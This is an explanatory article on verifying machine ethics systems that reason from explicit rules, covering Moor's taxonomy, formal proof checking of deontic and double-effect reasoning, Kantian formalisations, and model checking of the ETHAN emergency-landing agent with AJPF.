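# Verifying machine ethics systems that reason from explicit rules

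## What an explicit ethical reasoner is and what verifying one could mean

Machine ethics is a field between computer science, robotics and philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that take right and wrong into account when they act. One long-standing approach is to write the ethics down. People supply rules, a ranking of harms, or numbers for how good and bad various outcomes are, and a program applies them to its options. A person or another program can then read and check the steps that led to each decision. How far such a check justifies trust in the decision depends on what "correct" could mean for such a machine, which is hard to define.

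### Four kinds of ethical machine

Researchers usually start from a classification by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) sorts machines by how ethics enters their working. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and an airliner has alarms that warn the pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct and works out what they require in a given situation, including when they conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting (do not harm humans, obey them, protect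 yourself, in that order of priority). A full ethical agent makes the same kind of judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

These boundaries are imprecise. In an earlier essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor granted that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. For example, a cash machine that reads its daily limit from a settings file has something like a written rule. For verification, the useful test is whether the representation of right and wrong is a separate object that somebody can inspect and change. An explicit ethical reasoner ("reasoner" for short) is a program that decides by applying such a written representation to its options.

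Reasoners raise a problem of responsibility that the other kinds of machine do not. The designer of a cash machine settles the ethics in advance and can test a fixed set of behaviours. A human adult answers for her own choices. A reasoner makes its ethical judgement while it is running, perhaps in a situation its designers did not foresee, but it did not choose its criteria and nobody can sensibly blame it for them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, conclude that the developer or deployer is responsible for ensuring that the reasoning is ethical. That person has to vouch for decisions the machine has not yet made, so Dennis and Fisher want a way to verify the reasoning.

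### Written rules, learned behaviour and mixtures

Dennis and Fisher take a second division from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. Top-down designers pick an ethical theory from philosophy and turn it into a procedure the machine can apply. Bottom-up designers have the machine learn ethical behaviour from data. Designers of hybrid systems have the machine learn some of the inputs to an ethical theory, such as how bad various outcomes are, and then apply the theory to them.

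Dennis and Fisher's earlier survey, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), includes two good examples. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a separate module that intercepts any proposed use of lethal force and vetoes it if it would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. The constraints came from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, so the design is top-down. GenEth, by Michael and Susan Anderson, is closer to a hybrid. Professional ethicists judge sample cases, and a learning program extracts from their judgements a principle for comparing two actions by their scores on features such as privacy or patient safety. Although the principle is learned, people can read it, and GenEth can use it to explain a choice.

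Both routes have well-known weaknesses. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or no action at all, and that some seem impossible to compute because any action has endless consequences. They were little more hopeful about raising a machine the way parents raise a child, because that method is unreliable even with children.

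The difference matters a great deal for verification. Computer scientists have decades of experience in proving things about programs that manipulate symbols, and they can apply it to written rules, including rules that a learning program has produced. Dennis and Fisher expect only probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, or else plain testing, for behaviour that stays inside a trained network. Research has nevertheless moved towards learning. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes a field that logic-based methods dominated in the early 2000s and that has since taken up reinforcement learning, but has engaged only slowly with large language models. In the Cosmos Institute essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the author regarded most earlier machine ethics as a waste of time and thinks that current language models probably reason about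 morals better than the median human. Even if that is right, these models supply no written standard against which anyone could check their decisions, and the case for explicit reasoners rests mostly on having one.

### The reasoner as a function

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, define a reasoner as a mathematical function. It takes a situation $s$ (a set of statements about the world), an ethical encoding $e$ and a set of actions $A$, and it returns the actions that are permitted:

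$$ER(s, e, A) \subseteq A$$

The ethical encoding is everything people supply about what matters and how the world works: rules, rankings, utilities (numbers for how good or bad an outcome is) and statements of cause and effect. The definition allows any form of encoding because existing systems differ so much.

The output is a set because several actions may pass, or none. One of the reasoners that Dennis and colleagues tested applies Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means, and it can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening in a simulated smart home, it permitted both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, so the team had to add a second reasoner, which compares utilities, to choose among the permitted actions. If no action passes, their program does nothing.

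A small example from the same paper shows a decision from start to finish. A smart home checks every ten minutes whether a light is on. If one is, the reasoner adds up the utilities of the state in which that light is off, and switches it off only if the total is above 0. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and the evening, and 0 at night, when people do not need to see. For an evening check the trace, meaning the recorded steps by which the reasoner reached its decision, runs like this:

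1. It is evening and a light is on.
2. The utilities in force are 1 for lights off and −10 for poor visibility.
3. Switching the light off in the evening causes poor visibility.
4. The total for switching off is 1 − 10 = −9.
5. −9 is not above 0, so the light stays on.

At night the total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off. In the daytime the utilities are the same as in the evening, but switching off the light does not affect visibility, so the −10 is not added, the total is 1, and the light goes off. The evening and daytime decisions differ only because of a statement about cause and effect, so that statement has to be correct as well as the utilities.

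Anyone can check these five lines. If they are correct, the decision has correctness of process, meaning that it follows from the encoding by the steps the chosen theory prescribes. But if somebody had typed −0.5 instead of the correct −10, the evening total would be 0.5 and the house would go dark during dinner, even though the trace would contain no error.

### Verification, validation, and two ways to prove a property

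Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its stated specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is what people need. Dennis and Fisher describe these as checking whether "we implemented the system correctly" and whether "we implemented the correct system". The mistyped −0.5 is a failure of validation, and rechecking the addition would not find it.

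Formal verification uses mathematical logic to check whether a system has a required property. The engineer writes the property as a formula $\varphi$ and then has two main ways to establish it. In a deductive proof, she describes the system as a formula $\psi_S$ and derives the property from that description ($\vdash \psi_S \Rightarrow \varphi$). In model checking, she builds a finite model $M$ of the system, and a program searches every possible run of the model for one that breaks the property. If it finds none, the property holds for the model ($M \models \varphi$).

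The lights example is simple enough to try both. Let $a$ be the utility of lights off and $v$ the utility of poor visibility. If $a + v \le 0$, the reasoner never switches off a light when doing so would cause poor visibility. The proof of this theorem takes one line, since the total in such a case is $a + v$ and the rule requires a total above 0. Deductive proof can cover infinitely many encodings at once, in this case every pair of numbers that meets the condition. But somebody has to find the proof, which can be hard for a realistic program.

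Model checking needs a particular encoding but much less ingenuity. Suppose the model also records whether anyone in the room is awake. There are then twelve possible situations, given three times of day, a light that is on or off, and somebody or nobody awake. Each decision depends only on the present moment, so the model checker has to search only those twelve. The property to check is that the reasoner never switches off a light if that leaves an awake person unable to see. The property holds in the daytime because people can see anyway. It holds in the evening because the total is −9, so the reasoner doesn't switch the light off. At night, with the light on and somebody awake, the total is 1, so the reasoner switches the light off and the property fails. The model checker returns that situation as a counterexample.

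Dennis and colleagues see counterexamples as a particular strength of the method, because a resident who has changed her home's settings can see the exact situation in which the change causes trouble. Their own fuller model gives people who are awake at night some utility from being able to see. It also has many more parts that can change, so the checker must search whole sequences of changing circumstances. They proved on this model that believing there is a fire always leads to an attempt to evacuate.

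The program in the lights example followed its specification, adding and applying the threshold correctly. But whoever set poor visibility to 0 at night had assumed that everyone would be asleep. A verification technique found this validation fault only because someone had included wakefulness in the model and written a property about people who are awake.

### Why "always does the right thing" is not a specification

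In the lecture slides *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis gives the obvious goal as proving that the system always does the right thing. Such a proof would need a formula that defines "the right thing" by determining which actions are acceptable in every situation the machine may meet. Allen and colleagues pointed out early that a good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision, but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior".

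The standard illustration is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Related cases involve pushing a person into the trolley's path, or killing one patient so that his organs can save five. Dennis and Fisher point out that slight changes in presentation alter people's judgements a good deal, and that people do not generally agree on the answer to many of these cases. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan discuss another case from the machine ethics literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but Hal has no permission to enter. An engineer could specify that the machine must advise Hal to break in, or that it must advise him not to, and could verify a program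 against either specification, but logic alone cannot determine which specification to choose.

Some ethical properties can be specified. Most decisions are not dilemmas, and Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan think that the field's closeness to moral philosophy has made it focus too much on dilemmas. People who consider buying a household robot mostly want to know whether it will break off its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Hardly anyone disputes that it should, and the property is easy to state. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends hand-written ethics for settings like this, where the answers are fairly uncontroversial. It is harder to specify that a machine always acts ethically, because machines also meet controversial cases. Even automatic lights can face one if one resident wants to read while another wants to sleep.

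In stakeholder sign-off, the people affected by a reasoner examine its encoding and approve it. Dennis and Fisher reject the suggestion that this may make the reasoner right by those people's standards and further verification unnecessary, because people can approve an encoding without seeing what follows from it.

### What trust could rest on instead

If nobody can write down the right answers, trust in a reasoner needs another basis, and researchers have explored three.

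One kind of evidence is the reasoning behind each decision. Moor thought that a robot's competence could be judged by comparing its decisions with human ones or by assessing its justifications, and that justifications would be more convincing because ethical decisions face "somewhat fuzzy standards that allow for disagreements". A person who rejects the advice to Hal may still accept that the machine reached it competently from a moral theory she does not share. Some reasoners also produce a formal proof with every decision.

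Another thing to verify is the reasoner itself. An engineer can try to prove that every decision the program could make has some general property, instead of reading traces one at a time. This might be a sanity property, a requirement that any acceptable reasoner should meet in every situation, such as always returning an answer. Engineers can require this without resolving moral dilemmas like the trolley problem. Dennis and Fisher have proved properties of this kind for working systems.

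The remaining option is to check the machine's verdicts. A tester describes situations, records what the machine would do, and compares this with what people consider right, without examining how the machine reached its verdicts. This method works on any machine, with or without a written encoding, but it requires cases on which people agree and gives direct evidence only about the situations tested.

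## The view that checked reasoning is enough

Researchers who would base trust on the reasoning behind each decision can point out that two machines may reach the same verdict for very different reasons. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) imagine two self-driving cars with the same options and the same utilities. Each must hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. The first car aims only to spare the human. The second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. A tester who records only what the cars do in this situation will rate them equally, but an inspector who can read the second car's intentions has good reason to take it off the road.

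Inspection also suits a machine that meets situations nobody foresaw. If the reasoner writes out a proof with each decision, a second program can check the proof before the machine acts and block the decision if the reasoning is faulty. The checker needs only the theory that people gave the machine and a way to test whether the decision follows from it, so it doesn't have to settle any moral question.

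### The four steps

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, defend the most ambitious version of this view. They set it out in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, where researchers who disagree present their positions side by side. They start from the claim that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous, and they propose four steps to make such agents safe:

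1. People choose an ethical theory, such as a form of utilitarianism, and then a specific code that falls under it. The Nuremberg Code and the US laws of war are examples of codes.
2. Engineers write the theory in a formal language, and an automated theorem prover generates proofs about what the agent must, may or must not do.
3. Engineers build this reasoning into the agent's operating system.
4. They install the result in a robot or other artificial agent.

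Engineers could do the third step more easily by adding safeguards on top of the operating system to restrict only the obviously dangerous capabilities, but this leaves room for harmful behaviour that nobody anticipated. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want an "ethical substrate" inside the operating system with which all of the agent's code must comply. They think only this design guarantees that the chosen theory stays in force when, for example, criminals attack the machine.

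After the fourth step, every action is by definition the conclusion of a formal proof or argument. Verifying it consists of "little more than matching each inference against one or more relevant schemata". An inference schema is a pattern for a permitted step in reasoning. The best known is modus ponens, which leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". An ethical schema might lead from "a human has commanded the robot to do this" to "the robot is obliged to do this", and a program can look for a match in the same way.

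Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give the example of a freight yard staffed by robots. The company chooses the principle of double effect, which permits an act with a bad effect only if the bad effect is neither intended nor a means to the good one, and the good outweighs it. One robot sees that a runaway train will destroy five other robots, but only one if it flips a switch. The robot flips the switch because it intends only to prevent the larger loss, and the smaller loss is a side effect. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think that governments could require transport companies to use such systems now if there were enough money and talent to build them. Eventually they would allow only formally verified AI systems to take actions with ethical impact.

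Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call it mathematically impossible to automate ethics with machine learning alone, because ethical principles are statements that have to be applied to the particular facts of a new case. Dennis, writing in the same paper, thinks that learned ethical reasoning may be good enough for some uses. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit a serious difficulty with the first step, choosing an ethical theory. As far as they can tell from formalising the main theories, these contradict one another, and they have not worked out a method for combining them. Somebody therefore has to choose, and every later check assumes that choice.

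### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a numbered list of statements. Each statement is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a schema that the proof names. Take a hospital robot $r$ that hands out medicine. Write $K(r, p)$ for "the robot knows that $p$" and $O(r, x)$ for "the robot is obliged to do $x$", and let $b$ stand for the patient in bed 4. The following proof shows that the robot is obliged to withhold penicillin from a patient called Ann:

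1. $K(r, \text{Allergic}(b))$. The robot knows that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin. (Premise)
2. $K(r, \text{Ann} = b)$. The robot knows that Ann is the patient in bed 4. (Premise)
3. $K(r, \text{Allergic}(\text{Ann}))$. The robot knows that Ann is allergic. (From 1 and 2, by the knowledge schema)
4. $K(r, \text{Allergic}(\text{Ann})) \to O(r, \text{withhold}(\text{Ann}))$. If the robot knows that Ann is allergic, it is obliged to withhold penicillin from her. (Premise)
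5. $O(r, \text{withhold}(\text{Ann}))$. The robot is obliged to withhold penicillin from Ann. (From 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

The knowledge schema comes from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, in which an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

The checker goes through the list once. It looks up lines 1, 2 and 4 among the permitted premises. For line 3, it confirms that lines 1 and 2 both begin with $K(r, \ldots)$, and that "Ann is allergic" follows from the two statements inside the brackets by replacing one name with another name for the same person. For line 5, it confirms that line 4 has the form "if line 3, then line 5".

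Now suppose nobody has told the robot who is in bed 4. Line 2 becomes the plain statement $\text{Ann} = b$, which is true but unknown to the robot. The other lines stay the same, except that line 3 now relies on swapping the names inside $K$. This step is illegal, since the robot can know something about the patient in bed 4 without knowing it about Ann. The checker finds no schema that leads from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, so it rejects the proof. Line 5 still has the form of modus ponens, but it depends on line 3, which failed.

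A programmer could easily miss this mistake, because Ann really is the patient in bed 4 and is allergic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a similar proof about an agent who knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A program that treats "knows" like any other predicate will substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the agent both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could then prove that any action is obligatory. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids the problem by replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol before it calls a standard prover, so the standard prover can't substitute names inside the statement.

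Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The prover has to find which schemas to apply to which lines, and the possibilities multiply at every step. These ethical logics build on first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), for which no program can always tell whether a conclusion follows, so a search may run forever. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, argue that logics for ethics need their own methods of automating proofs, and they sketch an algorithm for part of the task. A checker does no searching and needs only one short routine for each schema, so it can be far smaller than the prover. People have to trust only the checker, because it will reject any bad proof, even if the prover is large, full of shortcuts or faulty.

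A passed check shows that the system reasoned correctly from its premises, but not that the premises are true. If the record for bed 4 is wrong, the five lines still pass, and Ann goes without a drug she may need.

Some ethical conditions are also hard to verify by matching. Logicians often write "this act is not forbidden" as "there is no proof that this act is forbidden". A checker can go through a proof that an act is forbidden line by line, but it has no lines to check if the claim is that no such proof exists. The prover has to search for a proof and fail, and people have to trust that it didn't miss anything. In many logics an engineer can show that no such proof exists by describing a possible situation where all the premises are true and the act is allowed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define knowledge, intention and obligation purely through proofs and reject reasoning about possible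 situations, so for these conditions they have to rely on the prover.

### From a logic of obligation to double effect

Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello made an early attempt in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a 2005 AAAI symposium paper. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. They encoded the rules of the philosopher John Horty's version, which deals with what agents ought to do, in a proof system called Athena, and gave one machine-checked proof as an example. They suggested that such proofs, translated into English, could also explain a robot's actions. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), they proposed a general method: robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

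The principle of double effect is harder to formalise than a list of duties because it depends on what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote it as four conditions. The act must not be forbidden. Its good effects must outweigh its bad ones by more than a set threshold. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones. No bad effect may be a means to a good one. They left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

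Their program decides whether a bad effect is a means by deleting every statement about the things involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect still comes about. They tried this on two cases in which a trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If the program deletes this person, the switch still saves the two, so his death is a side effect. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. If the program deletes him, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means.

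The simulations of the two cases used 39 and 38 formulas. Each death counted as −1 and the threshold was 0.5, so saving two people at the cost of one exceeded the threshold in both cases. ShadowProver took 0.57 seconds to verify the conditions on prohibition and intention for both cases together, 0.49 seconds to verify that the switch passes the condition on means, and 0.055 seconds to verify that the push fails it. These results match common human judgements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the obligation to save people as a premise rather than having the program derive it, just as experimenters tell human subjects what the goal is.

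They concede that their definition of a means is imperfect. It gives odd results when two events involve the same object, such as hitting a window with a bat and the window breaking, because if the program deletes the window, no window breaks. They also accept that nobody can verify double effect for a complete black box. An inspector must at least be able to read the system's intentions and prohibitions, and asking the system to report its intentions means relying on its honesty.

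### LogiKEy and the logic of Kant's universal law

Bringsjord and his colleagues mostly worked with their own family of logics. A group around Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leon van der Torre instead developed a method, now known as LogiKEy, for designing and comparing many logics. Van der Torre summarised it in the research seminar report *Ethics and Trust* (2019), by Fisher, List and colleagues. The group holds that no single deontic logic suits every application and that the standard one leads to well-known paradoxes. For example, it allows the step from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post the letter or burn it". A checker for that logic would pass this step, although it is absurd as advice, so the choice of schemas needs as much care as the choice of premises.

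With LogiKEy, a designer defines the meaning of words like "obligatory" inside higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose logic that already has good provers. She can then try a deontic logic on examples, see what follows, and change it without writing a new prover. LogiKEy's developers formalised logics for ethical theories and demonstrated the method on an example. The method doesn't by itself prove that any particular act is right or wrong.

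Kant's ethics is attractive to logicians because his first principle doesn't mention any particular kind of act. It tells people to act only on maxims (personal principles of the form "I will do this for that purpose") that they could will everyone to follow. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, formalised a related test. Suppose that agent $a$ performs action $A$ for reasons $C$. The reasons are acceptable only if

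$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \land A(a) \land \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". So $a$ must be able to rationally believe that she could still act for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would lock them away, and he could no longer get away with it.

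In 2022 Singh formalised Kant's principle in a deontic logic for conditional obligations and tested it in Isabelle, a widely used theorem prover. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), Olson aimed to better explain why bad maxims are self-defeating. In Olson's logic, nobody can will both a thing and its opposite, anyone who wills something also wills what follows from it, and anyone who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose. A maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from supposing that an agent wills it and also wills that everyone with her purpose acts as she does.

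In the first example, Karli wants to get travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. Olson supplies three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises, and Karli's promise won't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim she wills that her promise get her the money, which is a contradiction. Olson proves in the same way that Karli may not murder a rival for a job and may not try to gain more leisure by never helping anyone. It follows that she must help somebody.

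Olson gives the proofs in prose, and a strict checker would reject one step of the first proof. Olson shows that promises don't bring in money in the imagined world, then replaces "promise" with "false promise", citing the rule for filling in a variable. But the formula has variables only for people, not for promises. Olson could easily fix this by stating the background fact for promises of every kind. Human readers will probably overlook the gap because the conclusion is so plausible, which is a good argument for having a machine check such proofs.

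A machine could not check whether somebody has described the maxim properly. Olson points out that if Karli's murder were described as "destroying a collection of cells", the logic might permit it. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who turns on his siren to reach an appointment with his boss. If his reasons include the boss and the heavy traffic, the plan passes, because such situations are rare and he could get away with it even if every driver did the same. But if his real reason is that he uses the siren whenever it is important to be on time, the plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning. Somebody still has to find this description before the proof begins, and Olson accepts that this probably takes moral judgement.

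### The argument from stakeholder sign-off

A checker doesn't test the premises, so trusting a decision also requires a reason to accept them. Stakeholder approval seems to provide one. If the people affected have approved the encoding and the program does only what follows from it, every decision applies values they have already endorsed, so by their standards the system is correct by construction. In the hospital example, the doctors would approve the rule about allergies, and the checker would make sure the robot applied it correctly.

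An advantage of this argument is that nobody has to find the true ethical theory. Vivek Nallur would use people's preferences even to choose between theories. His example is a telepresence robot, which carries a video link around an old patient's home. A caregiver wants to see the patient, who is in the bedroom and expects privacy. Reasoning from duties and reasoning from consequences may give different answers. Nallur proposes that the robot follow whichever principle the people immediately affected have said they prefer in such a case, which would make its behaviour predictable.

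The patient and the caregiver may prefer different principles, in which case someone must decide whose preference counts. Nallur also cites evidence that people waver between principles when they face a concrete harm, so they may no longer want what they approved in advance. He and his co-authors, including Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, agree that testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment are all essential at present.

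### What both arguments assume

Both arguments assume that the encoded rules match the intended ones. Even experts publish encodings that do not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first condition for double effect is that the act is not forbidden, but their printed formula has an extra negation sign. Taken literally, it requires that the act cannot be proved free of prohibition, so an act that is provably allowed would fail. If the premises don't address whether an act is forbidden, the act passes both the intended condition and the printed one, so testing such a case would not reveal the error.

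In Olson's corollary, the problem is instead that the formula does not match its description in words. The corollary is described as showing that Karli must help somebody, but the formula means that she must help somebody in order to have leisure time, because obligations in this logic attach to an act together with its purpose. The formula follows correctly from Olson's definitions, so a proof checker would accept it. Dennis makes a similar point about double effect in a smart home, which will light an evacuation at night only if engineers have classified the use of electricity correctly.

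The other assumption is that a person can follow the trace. A program can check a proof of any length, but it cannot check whether the premises are true or leave out an important fact, so a person has to read the premises. The trolley cases involve only a few people and two tracks, yet each needed almost 40 formulas, and realistic problems will need more. Some of the formulas nest statements about obligation inside statements about belief. Most doctors and patients cannot read this notation. They would have to approve an English translation instead, and somebody else would have to check that it matches the formulas.

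## The view that the reasoner itself must be proved correct

An aviation authority has to decide whether an uncrewed aircraft may fly before the aircraft has made any decisions, so the authority has no traces to read. According to *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, authorities face the same problem with human pilots, and they assume that a pilot has ordinary ethical standards and will, for example, break the Rules of the Air (the traffic rules of aviation) to save a life. They have to assume this because nobody can work out in advance what a person will do. Engineers can examine a program in advance, however, so an authority could ask for evidence about every decision the program might make.

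A proof checker of the kind Bringsjord and Govindarajulu propose catches a faulty decision just before the machine acts, which may be too late. An aircraft running out of fuel, for example, must still land even if the checker rejects its landing plan. A fault can also stay hidden for years until the circumstances that reveal it occur together. Dennis and Fisher therefore want to prove once, before anyone uses the machine, that the reasoner follows its theory in every case. In their 2018 survey, they justify the effort by comparison with safety. People already demand high standards of verification for systems that could injure someone, and Dennis and Fisher think the same standards should apply to any system that could seriously damage something a community counts as a moral value.

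Bonnet, Mermet and Simon share this aim in *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* (multi-agent systems). They note that widely shared moral rules often conflict, so people use ethical rules to decide which moral rule to promote. They propose using formal verification to show that an agent follows a given ethical rule.

### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher note that programmers can implement a set of rules wrongly, or the rules can fail to reflect people's values. Both mistakes are easy to make even in small systems. The rules of one fairly simple care robot, built with the Andersons' GenEth, divide the possible comparisons between two actions into 13 regions.

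In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher propose a class of provable properties for each kind of error. Proving properties of the first class shows that the programmers implemented the reasoning mechanism correctly. Many ethical theories rank options from better to worse, and for these the engineer can usually require the least-worst property, under which the reasoner picks an option that violates a principle only if every other option is at least as bad according to its own theory. People can check whether the program follows the ranking even if they strongly disagree with it.

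Properties of the second class establish that people identified the right rules. The engineer describes a scenario in which the right answer is clear and checks that the reasoner gives it. The scenario can be broad, like the fire in the smart home, or as detailed as an ordinary test case. If the mechanism is correct but the answer is wrong, someone supplied the wrong rules.

Dennis and Fisher say that these classes correspond "in many ways" to verification and validation. An engineer can prove either kind of property with a model checker. The standard for the least-worst property comes from the encoding itself, while the standard for a scenario property comes from what people want, so a scenario property can show that the encoding is mistaken. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis also lists sanity properties, such as a safety concern or legal constraint that overrides everything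 else.

### How AJPF runs a program on every input

Dennis and Fisher's group does its proofs with the MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework. Its AIL toolkit helps programmers write interpreters in Java for autonomous agent languages, and its model checker, AJPF, checks agents written in those languages. The agents decide what to do by applying rules to their beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing).

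Ordinary model checking examines an engineer's model of a program, which may differ from the real program. AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, runs the Java program itself on a modified virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and try a different path. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, point out that this makes a separate model unnecessary, so the results apply to the program that AJPF runs. But that program has to be in Java, so they first had to rewrite an earlier robot's decision module from Python.

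Dennis explains the method with a vehicle whose program has two rules: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. The engineer replaces the sensors with an artificial environment that can supply any combination of beliefs. The search then runs like this:

1. AJPF runs the program until it asks what it perceives.
2. The environment supplies one combination of beliefs, such as an obstacle and no path.
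3. The program continues until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined.
4. AJPF goes back to the point where the program asked, and the environment supplies the next combination.
5. The search ends when no combinations are left or when a run breaks the property.

The property to be checked is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. The agent may believe that there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither. Only believing both causes difficulty, because the rule to stop and the rule to follow the path then both apply. Many agent languages use the first applicable rule in the list, which here tells the vehicle to stop. If the programmer had written the rules in the opposite order, the vehicle would follow the path towards the obstacle, and AJPF would return this combination of beliefs as a counterexample.

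The model of the environment does not need to exclude unlikely or even nonsensical combinations, so the result holds however the world behaves. But the result covers only what the agent believes and tries to do. If the camera misses an obstacle, the property still holds even though the vehicle drives on. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they think engineers can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

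### An aircraft that runs out of approved plans

ETHAN is an agent language that Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster developed to control an uncrewed aircraft in emergencies. They published a prototype first, then the full study, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, in 2016. In normal flight the aircraft uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, which the team assumes are ethical. The ethical reasoning starts only when no normal plan applies or one has failed. The agent then requests new plans from a route planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks violating.

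Arkin's ethical governor can rely on vetoes because not firing a weapon is always possible, but an aircraft in the air has to choose some plan. ETHAN therefore treats its principles as constraints that it may violate when it has no better option. The 2016 policy contains four, with the worst to violate first:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

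These principles are too general to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. So the programmers write a list of specific principles for each phase of flight, with those that are worse to violate ranked higher.

To compare two plans, ETHAN in effect ignores the principles that both would violate and checks each plan's most serious remaining violation. The plan with the more serious one loses. If they are equally serious, the plan with more violations loses. A plan that violates nothing beats any plan that violates something.

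The emergency landing shows how this works. The aircraft receives a low-fuel alert and cannot find a safe landing site, so it asks for new plans. In the prototype study, the planner returns three:

| Plan | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
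| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Landing on the road and landing in the field of people both break the low-flying rule, so that rule doesn't affect the choice between them. The road's remaining violation concerns infrastructure, at rank 4, and the field's concerns people, at rank 5, so the road is better. The road and the field with power lines share the infrastructure and low-flying violations. Setting those aside leaves two violations against the field and none against the road, so the aircraft lands on the road.

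A programmer could easily implement the ranking by adding up the ranks. The totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, so this program would also choose the road, and an observer would think it correct. If the road is closed, however, ETHAN compares the two fields, crosses out the low-flying rule, and chooses the power lines, because their worst violation is 4 and the worst for the people is 5. The program that adds would land among the people, because 7 is less than 10. A proof of the least-worst property has to cover this case too, so the faulty program could not be proved correct.

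### Three searches, and what they proved

The 2016 study adds a fourth landing option, an empty field, which violates nothing. The team let AJPF vary the situation in three ways, which Dennis summarises:

- The plans had no content, and AJPF tried every combination of principles they might violate. It checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and AJPF varied which plans were available. It checked, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was not available.
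- The plans and consequences were again fixed, and AJPF varied whether each plan succeeded. It checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical option.

The search over plans without content is the most general test of the mechanism, and it would reveal the fault in the program that adds ranks. Dennis and Fisher treat the search over available landing sites as a check on the rules, because it compares the aircraft's choices with the behaviour the team wanted.

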